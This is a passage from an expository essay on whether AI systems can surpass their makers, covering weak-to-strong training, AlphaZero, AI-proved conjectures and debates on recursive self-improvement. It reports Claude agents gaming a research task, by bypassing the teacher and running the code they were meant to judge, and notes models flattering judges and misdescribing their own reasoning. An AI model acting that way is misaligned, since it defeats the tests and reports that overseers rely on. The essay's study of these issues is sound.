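Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of the answers right, the student it trains gets 75 per cent, and the ceiling is 80 per cent. The student has recovered (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 15/20, or 75 per cent, of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling, while a student that only copied the weak model would score 60 per cent and recover none of it.

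The team tried this on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. In nearly every case, the student did better than its teacher. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when taught by a model at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the team also rewarded it for sticking to its own confident answers, even where the teacher disagreed.

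In chess, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers. They did better in small steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one. Students predicting people's preferences recovered only about 10 per cent, and small steps didn't help. This was the most discouraging result, because companies rely on that task to train chatbots. Burns and his colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human judgements would probably not be enough for superhuman models.

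A student can surpass its teacher because its ability comes from earlier training. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal from text, and the weak labels mainly showed it which task to do. The teacher's random mistakes are hard to learn because they don't form a pattern. But if the student trains on the labels for too long, it starts to learn the teacher's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once.

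These experiments are encouraging about whether people could direct a machine more capable than themselves, but Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments differ from that situation. Both models had learned from text written by people, who can do the tasks, so GPT-4 had in effect already seen good performance. Nobody can show a superhuman machine examples of superhuman work in the same way. Such a machine might also easily predict what human judges would say, including their mistakes, and give them that instead of the truth. Burns and colleagues also had the correct answers, which they needed to calculate the gap. People who trained a machine to do work they couldn't judge would have no ceiling to compare it with, so they wouldn't know how much of its ability they had recovered.

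*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits on success come from the teacher and from what the student's training rewards. The teacher has to be fairly accurate on new examples and well calibrated, meaning that when it is 70 per cent sure, it is right about 70 per cent of the time. The student shouldn't train for too long. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 10 and the disagreement is 4, measured in the same units, the student's error is at most 6. Without those assumptions, disagreement might equally mean that the student is wrong.

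In April 2026, Anthropic published an experimental follow-up, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which gave the problem to AI systems. A teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion had to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods, and the best recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. Their best method recovered 97 per cent, at a total cost of about $18,000.

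Some of their methods are easy to understand. One, which recovered 68 per cent, trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, and then on all of them. Another, which recovered 93 per cent, looks for judgements that are both confident and consistent. If the student prefers reply A to reply B, it should still prefer A when their order is reversed. People can check for consistency without knowing which reply is better, but consistency can't show that a judgement is right, since a judge with a firm prejudice will also be consistent.

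The methods worked less well on other tasks and on a larger model. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one recovered 94 per cent of the gap on a mathematics task but only 47 per cent on a coding task. The second best recovered 75 per cent in mathematics and made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, it improved the score by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. They tested only one method, and they suspect they drew out the larger model's own opinions too crudely.

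The Claude agents also cheated, although the researchers had tried to design tasks that resisted shortcuts. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. In coding, one ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read the results. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries.

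Wen and colleagues hid the correct answers from the agents, but a server that held them scored every attempt, and the agents could submit as many as they liked. The result therefore shows how much selection can achieve with a good test, but not that people or machines can do without one. Anthropic similarly concludes that the hard part of such research may shift from having ideas to evaluating them. It warns that AI systems could eventually produce an "alien science" whose methods and results people can't verify, although its researchers could still follow what these agents had done.

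In a later project, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for common faults such as deception and flattery. Anthropic says measuring the success of such research is "enormously challenging". A benchmark for deception can count only the lies its makers know how to detect, so a model that learned to tell subtler lies would get a better score.

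## Whether systems built without understanding exceed their makers

Games and mathematics are good places to look for machines that already exceed their makers, because people can recognise a won game of chess or a checked proof without being able to produce either. If the makers understood how such a machine achieves its results, it would not support the view that selection and learning can surpass the designer. Deep Blue was a mixed case because its engineers wrote the search and much of the chess knowledge, whereas AlphaZero's makers supplied far less.

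### Chess from the rules alone

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how they gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and nothing else about the game. It had no book of openings, no games by masters, and no list of features like Samuel's. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then uses these numbers to decide which lines to explore. The program learns like this:

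1. It starts with random parameters, so it plays very badly.
2. It plays a game against itself, and searches before each move.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine who has won.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters so that the network's forecasts come closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities come closer to what the search preferred.
5. It plays the next games with the new parameters.

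In the fourth step, the program reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result, v is the forecast, p(a) is the probability that the network gave to move a, and π(a) is the share of the search that went to that move. (The full version also has a term that keeps the parameters small.) Suppose the network forecast 0.2 for the side that went on to win. The first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Suppose the network gave two moves probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, but the search rated the first move higher and devoted 80 per cent of its effort to it. The second part is about 1.03, and it would fall to 0.50 if the network's probabilities matched the search shares.

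AlphaZero's search usually finds a better move than its network's first guess because the search looks ahead. The network is then trained to predict what the search would find, which gives the next search better guesses to start from, so the search keeps improving too. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the training games.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was outperforming Stockfish, a world-champion chess program that people had refined over many years. Once fully trained, it won 28 games of a hundred-game match and drew the other 72. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, nearly 900 times as many as AlphaZero. Critics complained that DeepMind had given Stockfish too little memory and a fixed minute for each move. In a thousand-game match that DeepMind reported the following year, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

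AlphaZero's makers did not need a theory of chess strategy. They examined the openings it had used against itself only after training, and found that it had discovered all twelve of the most popular human ones. They did understand how to make a program that learns board games. The same method mastered Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the engineers had to change only the network's input and output layers. But they trained a separate network for each game, so no single network could play all three.

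### A strong player made from weak ones

AlphaZero could exceed people partly because it never imitated them. Language models begin by imitating human writing, so one might expect them to be at best as good as the people they copy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a fairly small language model on games from Lichess, a free chess site, using only games between players below a certain rating. The model learned to continue the written record of a game one character at a time. They gave it no rules, no view of the board and no reward for winning.

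Zhang and colleagues trained three such models, on players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, and tested each in 300 games against Stockfish at low settings. The first two models both played at close to 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score about 93 per cent. A person rated 1000 could therefore train a model on the games of other people at that level, and it would beat any of them nearly every time. This is close to what Ashby wanted from his mediocre player's machine, though Zhang's models needed no trial and error at chess.

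The improvement depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model makes each move as often as it predicts the players would. Near zero, it always makes the move it predicts is most likely. Suppose that in a certain position 40 per cent of players find the winning move and 10 per cent play each of six bad ones. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the winning move 40 per cent of the time, like the players. Near zero it always plays that move, as if the players had voted, because their mistakes are spread out and the winning move is the most common choice. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting a model can't beat its best source at a temperature of 1. They also found that lowering the temperature helps a lot in a few positions and very little in most, as one would expect if weak players lose mainly through occasional blunders.

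A vote fails when most voters make the same mistake. If 60 per cent of the players fell into one trap, the model would fall into it every time. That may explain why the third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, played no better than they did. Zhang and colleagues found that the stronger group's moves varied less in common positions. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 in the same way. They also warn that their result is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

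Voting is only one way for an imitator to outdo its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three, and tested them with made-up facts about fictional people and places:

- **Cancelling errors.** Each of 100 simulated experts knew only a fifth of the facts and was wrong about the rest, each in a different way. A model trained on their writing still answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. On average, 20 experts agreed on the right answer while the other 80 scattered.
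- **Choosing the right expert.** Each expert knew 1 per cent or 10 per cent of the facts. With enough experts, the model got nearly everything right, as long as they wrote more about what they knew than about what they didn't.
- **Combining knowledge.** One expert might know who employs Ana, and another where that firm has its headquarters, while nobody knows which city Ana's employer is in. A model answered 34 per cent of such questions, against 20 per cent for simple shortcuts. When it could write down the intermediate step, it answered more than 60 per cent.

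The second of these explains why a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky with equal competence, which hardly any of the people who wrote its training text could do. The third comes closest to discovery, because the sources contain all the pieces of the answer but never the answer itself. Abreu and colleagues say their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills.

### Students that overtake their teachers

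In the earlier experiments where weak models taught strong ones, the student was larger than the teacher and had learned more beforehand, but a smaller student can also outperform its teacher. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, had a small model attempt simulated household tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it on a side table, while a model several times its size corrected each decision. The student's success rate started at 16.5 per cent, compared with the teacher's 68.9. During training the student's rate rose to 82.8 per cent, then fell to 73.7.

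Zhong and colleagues explain this with a model of a task that takes two decisions. The teacher gets each one right 83 per cent of the time, so it succeeds in 0.83 × 0.83, or 69 per cent, of its attempts. The student gets the first right 99 per cent of the time but the second only 10 per cent, so it succeeds in about 10 per cent. If training raises the student's accuracy on the second decision to 83 per cent before it lowers its accuracy on the first, the student's success rate reaches 0.99 × 0.83, or 82 per cent. If training goes on, the student's accuracy on the first decision also falls to the teacher's 83 per cent.

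They then changed the method so that the student stopped copying the teacher wherever its own choice had led to success. These students scored as much as 20 points higher than their teachers. The only extra information this required was whether each attempt had worked. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), a similar change let a small model average 76.1 per cent on six tests, against 73.8 for the larger model that taught it. With the ordinary method, the small model scored below its teacher.

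*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a simple kind of statistical learner, a student's error can shrink at the best possible rate as it sees more examples, even if the teacher labelling them never improves. Such results contradict the idea that a successor can have only the abilities its teacher had. But *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students tend to inherit their teachers' systematic mistakes, as Zhang's third chess model may have done.

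### The mathematics of 2026

In all these experiments, somebody already knew the answers or had a stronger program to compare with. Open problems in mathematics are a harder test because nobody knows the answers, including the people who built the machine. In 2025 the best AI systems matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The next year they began solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

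In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows faster than that.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The problem is about which calculations are hard, and it concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts that make it easy to compute even for large grids. A 20-by-20 grid takes a few thousand steps, whereas adding up the permanent's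 products one at a time would take more than 10¹⁸. The new proofs establish that for any method of computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications, the number of steps grows explosively with the size of the grid.

The most famous result is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that, as the upper limit of the count rises, this error never grows much faster than the limit's square root. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written for the proof checker Lean. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community blog.

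According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Together they produced a proof that no mathematician had found alone, and it is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to each.

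OpenAI's results of 6 October are easier to credit to the model because most of them came from a single prompt, as *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them. OpenAI listed 63 per cent of these as fully solved and 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Each took about as much computing as a ChatGPT Pro subscriber would use in three hours. The model made no publishable progress on nine in ten of the problems, but people had solved none of them.

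In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so AI's success does not come mainly from searching for counterexamples, which are easy to recognise.

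AI has surpassed its makers at finding answers to questions of this kind, and in many cases it has surpassed the whole community of mathematicians. This is the most consequential version of the puzzle, but so far AI has done this in only one kind of work.

### Outside mathematics

Several other narrow systems outperform people and the methods people designed. DeepMind's GraphCast learned to forecast the weather from decades of past weather data, without being given the equations that describe the atmosphere. In 2023 it beat the leading conventional forecast, which uses those equations, on 90 per cent of the measures DeepMind tested.

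General-purpose models are more uneven. In April 2026, copies of Claude outdid two human researchers at getting a strong model to learn from a weak one. But in October, the best model still scored far below people on the test of inference from pictures. Even the larger model in Zhong and colleagues' experiment failed almost a third of its imaginary household chores, though it was far from the most capable model of its day. The new mathematics has so far had little effect outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but he expects such uses to follow if mathematicians come to understand the ideas in them.

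A model that can settle famous conjectures may be unable to tell whether a bookcase has room for another book, so success in mathematics is a poor guide to what a model can do elsewhere. Most people would find such uneven ability very odd in a person, but calculators have it too. No current system is broad enough to fit Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

### What the builders understand

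The builders of these systems understand the training process well. Silver and colleagues could write AlphaZero's learning rule on one line. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final training error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, but it also said that some of GPT-4's abilities remained hard to predict. Even the training process can surprise the people who run it. The rule in Zhong and colleagues' experiment only moves the student closer to the teacher, and nobody designed it to make the student surpass the teacher.

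Builders know much less about what the process produces. In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it did not understand how its models do most of the things they do. The next month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this lack of understanding was essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Interpretability researchers are trying to reduce it by studying what happens inside trained networks.

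Jack Lindsey and his colleagues at Anthropic published some of the most detailed work of this kind in 2025. They built a simplified stand-in for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they could label many of the internal signals and trace how one led to another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a signal for Texas appeared before the answer, Austin. When they replaced that signal with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model was combining two facts, as in Abreu and colleagues' third test, rather than recalling a memorised answer.

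They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of signals estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. Nobody had programmed this method. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Like the shoppers who chose the right-most stockings, it gave a plausible but incorrect account of its own reasoning.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each explanation took hours of work on a short text. Nothing comparable exists for the months of reasoning behind the Riemann proof. Its author cannot explain even the finished proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, which passed 250,000 pages before he called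 it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

People can come to understand a system after it already works, much as Polanyi's cyclists could ride before anyone had explained how. Lisa Schut and her colleagues extracted some of AlphaZero's ideas from its network and, in work published in 2025, taught them to four chess grandmasters through examples. All four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. Zhong and colleagues could identify which decision had gone wrong, and roughly when, for most of the tasks their student forgot.

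The builders needed to know a great deal about mathematics, computing and learning, but they did not need a theory of how people play chess or find proofs, or of how their own machines would do so. This refutes the premise that a designer must understand how an ability works in order to create it.

### Whose ability is it?

A sceptic might reply that the machines only return what humanity put into them. Mathematicians have found plenty of evidence for this. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's solutions used it on two problems that, he says, "could not be farther apart". The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Klainerman reports that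 Tristan Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge and AI on the Navier–Stokes equations, credits two other mathematicians with the ideas behind their approach.

The October solutions did something that no one whose writing went into the model had done. This matters if all those people count as the designer, because beating any one of them would then be unremarkable. Sauer's trick was already in print, and any expert could have applied it to those two problems, but none had. Sauer himself called the solutions deeply creative. Human mathematicians also work with ideas they learned from others, and they still get credit for their theorems.

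Averaging can't account for these results either, since no vote among mathematicians would have produced a proof that none of them had. Klainerman points out that published mathematics leaves out the thinking that led to it, which he takes as a limitation of models that learn from text. But if the text never showed how people found their proofs, the models can't simply have copied their method of finding proofs from it. Klainerman mentions in a note that some systems also train on feedback about their own attempts at problems, much as AlphaZero did, and this is a likely source of the method.

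### Who chose the problems

People also decided what the machines should work on. Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and the rules of chess define winning. Klainerman thinks this matters a great deal, because standard tests of intelligence leave out the ability to choose worthwhile goals and to judge when to persist, change direction or give up.

Klainerman's best example is the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's solution involves a fluid pushed by a specially designed outside force, which the official statement of the problem allows. Klainerman considers the resulting flows highly unphysical and thinks we learn little about real fluids from them. He would have thought it "professional malpractice" to encourage someone to construct such a solution before computers could help. He thinks the important question, which the solution leaves open, is whether fluids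 behave well outside some exceptional set of starting conditions, and he considers that question far beyond both people and AI.

But people can supply a goal without supplying the ability to reach it, just as someone can ask an architect for a house that will survive an earthquake without designing it. Klainerman's objection therefore doesn't challenge the machines' superiority at finding proofs, but it does raise doubts about their ability to pose questions. Those doubts are reasonable, but the evidence for them is thin because companies have mostly asked their models for answers, not questions. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would also be proposing new conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible. Neither man has much evidence yet, and a model that regularly proposed conjectures mathematicians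 wanted to work on would largely settle the disagreement.

### The comparison with synthetic life

Klainerman asks whether AlphaZero is more intelligent than its engineers "simply because it vastly surpasses them at chess or Go". It clearly isn't, because on Bostrom's definition, or any other that accounts for breadth, people who can talk, cook and write software are more intelligent than a program that can only play board games. Modern language models are a harder case. They exceed any single one of their makers across a wide range of abstract work, but do worse at tasks their makers find trivial. Calling either side more intelligent requires deciding how much the picture test should count against the mathematics.

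Klainerman thinks that success at separate tasks may never produce a mind, and he compares trying to make a mind with trying to make life. Chemists have tried for about seventy years to turn ordinary chemicals into something that copies itself and evolves, and they have succeeded with many of the parts. In 2010 a team put a synthetic genome in control of a bacterial cell, and others have since made DNA evolve inside artificial compartments. But the parts don't yet sustain one another. In one experiment he cites, a reaction that worked by itself gave a much lower yield when another compound was present. The chemist James Tour says that researchers couldn't assemble a working cell even if they had a fully equipped laboratory and every molecule they asked for.

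Klainerman mainly has in mind a machine that would keep improving itself without human help, which is far more than solving problems on request. The comparison is fair as a warning against counting up separate successes. AlphaZero, for example, mastered three games one at a time but was still not a general player.

It is less convincing as an account of how engineers make language models, because they don't assemble the models from parts that each do one thing. A single training process produces one network that can write a sonnet, add two numbers and prove a theorem. Chemists trying to create life also have no equivalent of gradient descent, so they can't calculate from a failed mixture which way to change every ingredient to bring the next one closer.

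## Whether a successor must understand itself to build a better one

People have built machines that outdo them at chess and at proving theorems without understanding how those machines do it. A machine that outdid people at designing machines could build a more capable successor, which could then build another. But perhaps a machine would first have to understand its own mind.

### Good's argument, step by step

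*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would then follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He thought people would need to know more about the human brain, human thought or both before they could design the first ultraintelligent machine. But his argument requires that machine only to be better than people at design, not to understand itself.

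The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three premises:

1. People will build AI, a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI++, which exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

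Each premise assumes that no obstacle, such as a war or a decision not to continue, stops the designers from using their abilities. Chalmers thinks such a decision is the most likely obstacle.

Going from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that designers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning rule or train for longer.

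A method can be extended even if nobody understands what it produces. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang doubts this. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes Chiang's essay on the fear that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves. Chiang objects that no one has shown which "knobs" a designer could turn to raise a system's intelligence without understanding it. When he wrote this in 2021, engineers already knew of at least three that work on language models: the size of the network, the amount of data and the amount of computing power. But increasing any of these is expensive, and a machine that only added more chips wouldn't get better at design.

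Chiang also compares self-improving programs to compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions for a computer. A compiler that makes programs faster can compile its own code and so become faster itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, suggests that the first pass might gain 20 per cent and the second 3 per cent, with no further gain after a few more. The compiler has a fixed set of optimizations and soon runs out of places to use them, so a system would have to find new ones to keep improving.

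The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

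Chalmers supports the thesis by pointing out that a relatively small difference in ability separated Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who would have designed nothing important. This is weak evidence, because several other people were designing computers at about the same time and all of them drew on earlier work. Chalmers also concedes that the thesis can be true on one scale of intelligence and false on another.

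He therefore offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence and requires only some ability, such as programming, that helps a system create successors with more of it. Whether other abilities would improve along with it is a separate question. There is some reason to doubt that they would, since some AI systems can prove famous conjectures but can't judge whether a bookcase has room for another book.

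### One mind or a whole civilisation

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, rejected Good's argument in a 2017 essay. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he says that of the billions of human brains that have existed, none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. He concludes that no single human can do it in one lifetime.

Most of Chollet's billions of trials never happened, because hardly any of those people tried to build a greater intelligence and nobody before the 1940s had an electronic computer. But he may well be right that one person couldn't do it alone, since one person couldn't build an airliner alone either. He believes that such work takes a whole civilisation. According to Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet thinks that civilisation already improves itself, but that bottlenecks and diminishing returns hold it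 to a roughly steady pace.

Vinding makes a similar point in *When Machines Improve Machines*, citing the software engineer Ramez Naam's observation that engineers already use their latest technology to build the next generation. A machine that helps design machines would add to the many tools engineers already use. A lone machine might not be the best at improving its own parts. Yampolskiy reports a suggestion that an AI would do better to earn money and buy hardware than to compete with a company like Intel.

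Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Human Go players learn from stronger players and a huge number of recorded games, and even the most talented person couldn't rediscover all that knowledge alone. AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, surpassed every human player after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky adds that civilisation also taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens". This is a good reply to the claim that knowledge has to come from a civilisation. But Go is unusually easy to teach oneself, because the rules settle who has won and a computer can play a game in almost no time, whereas scientists have to wait for their experiments.

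The line between one mind and a civilisation is also less clear for machines than for people. Anyone with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a model and let them share results, as the nine copies of Claude did when working on weak-to-strong training. But a group of copies may be worse than a group of different people at catching mistakes that all its members tend to make.

Chollet also argues that a machine could not improve a general problem-solver because none can exist. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI answers with an old rule for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) chance of landing heads, so after four heads in a row it gives heads a 5/6 chance. The rule adapts to a coin with any bias, so it is more general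 than one that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. A person is more general still, because they also notice when heads and tails alternate. None of these predictors beats guessing if every sequence is equally likely, but the real world is full of patterns, so a machine could still become more general there.

### Whether the gains would shrink

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the proportionality thesis. He considers the claim that machines' general intelligence will grow ever faster through recursive self-improvement and cause a break in human history, but he thinks improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

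According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Thorstad thinks a misunderstanding underlies Bostrom's claim that a roughly constant design effort has doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. If the claim were true, more intelligent designers could expect to speed up the doubling. But the effort was far from constant. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips improved at a steady rate only because the research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year.

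Diminishing returns don't rule out an intelligence explosion. Bloom's figures describe a human workforce, which no company could double in a year. If machines do the research, the workforce can grow as fast as companies can add chips or make the machines more efficient. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find, and slows down if it doesn't.

A machine can also make small gains in several places at once. *Levels of AI self improvement* argues that improvements in hardware, learning, code and organisation could together produce a mild form of superintelligence, even if each soon ran into diminishing returns. For example, five independent improvements of 20 per cent would multiply to a factor of about 2.5. That one-time gain could be enough to surpass people at many tasks, but it would not be an intelligence explosion.

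### A barrier to self-understanding

Yampolskiy suspects that a mind capable of improving itself may have to be more complex than it can understand. A squirrel, for example, can't understand how its own brain works. A machine that starts out able to understand itself might lose that ability as it improves, because each improvement adds complexity. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He also notes that programmers have access to their own source code, their DNA, and still don't know how it produces their intelligence.

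The comparison with programmers is evidence against the claim that a machine must understand itself to build a better one. Programmers don't understand how DNA makes them intelligent, but they have built machines that surpass them at mathematics. They did it by training a separate system, without editing themselves. A machine could do the same, even if it understood itself no better than programmers do.

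Yampolskiy also offers a proof that no program can deliberately make itself more capable. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The rewriting was one of the steps it took to reach the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. But this counts a program as already able to do anything it could do after any amount of work on itself. By that standard, Samuel's checkers program could beat him before it had played a game. In reply to a related argument, *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* says that a program may be able to simulate every machine it could build, but the machine may run much faster than the simulation.

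The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed a more exact limit, based on Kolmogorov complexity. One argument against recursive self-improvement in *Is there a model for RSI?*, a 2008 post to an AI mailing list, was that no Turing machine can output a machine more complex than itself. Peter de Blanc answered with a counterexample, which McCabe (2008) quotes in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*. His example is a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in its memory. It has infinitely many descendants, all different. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so some descendants must be more complex than the first machine.

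But the machines become more complex extremely slowly. The code of the first machine and the number n are enough to describe the nth. Writing n takes about log₂ n binary digits, so even the millionth machine takes only about 20 more bits to describe than the first. Mahoney showed that the same reasoning applies to any program that improves itself without input. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge.

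But a limit on complexity doesn't limit ability, and this one no longer holds once a machine takes in data or runs experiments. It therefore applies to a mind that improves only by thinking, without outside input, and hardly at all to an AI system in a laboratory.

### Programs that can read their own code

Yampolskiy raises one more difficulty, which is that a system might need all its memory to model itself, and would then need a model of that model, and so on without end. Stephen Kleene had proved a theorem in 1938 that removes most of this difficulty. An instruction in English shows how:

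Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will print its exact text. The instruction contains a description of part of itself and a rule for rebuilding the whole from that description, because it can't contain a complete copy of itself. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine uses its tape in much the same way. Kleene's second recursion theorem generalizes this from printing to any procedure that a computer can carry out on a program's code. For each such procedure, there is a program that carries it out on its own code.

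Zhang and colleagues, whose July 2026 paper revives von Neumann's conjectured complexity threshold, use the theorem to design a program that improves itself:

1. It rebuilds its own code from a stored description.
2. It simulates that code for a limited number of steps. Without the limit, a simulation of code that never stops would never stop either.
3. An evaluator judges the simulated run.
4. A modifier rewrites the code in the light of that judgement and outputs a successor, which goes through the same steps.

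They call this ability to simulate oneself introspection. It involves no feelings or awareness, and it isn't understanding. A program can print and run its own code without understanding why the code works, just as a cell can copy its DNA.

Their main theorems are that such a program can reach any code through a finite series of rewrites, and that no part of it is immune to change. These results are limited because their proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that works through every possible text in order, so the program cannot identify a better version of itself when it reaches one.

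Zhang and colleagues also prove a converse, that a program must contain a description of itself and the means to read it if it receives no outside copy of its code and can deliberately make any change to any part of itself. The proof is sound, but a designer rarely needs that much control. Gradient descent improves a network without giving it a description of itself. Zhang and colleagues exclude blind mutation, which they describe as degenerative, but mutation combined with selection produced the human brain.

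Another of their theorems shows that no program can decide, for every possible successor, whether that successor will perform above a given standard. A self-improving program must therefore accept some successors it shouldn't or reject some that are good enough, however well it knows its own code.

The introspection threshold is a conjecture by Zhang and colleagues that a system can keep improving without human help only if it starts with this ability to describe and simulate itself. They expect systems without it to stall or get worse. They think today's language models have only "quasi-introspection", because a model can often judge whether it knows an answer but can't inspect its own parameters while it runs, and there are far too many parameters to fit in its input. They accept that this assessment of current designs doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem. Experiments have given conflicting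 results on whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can.

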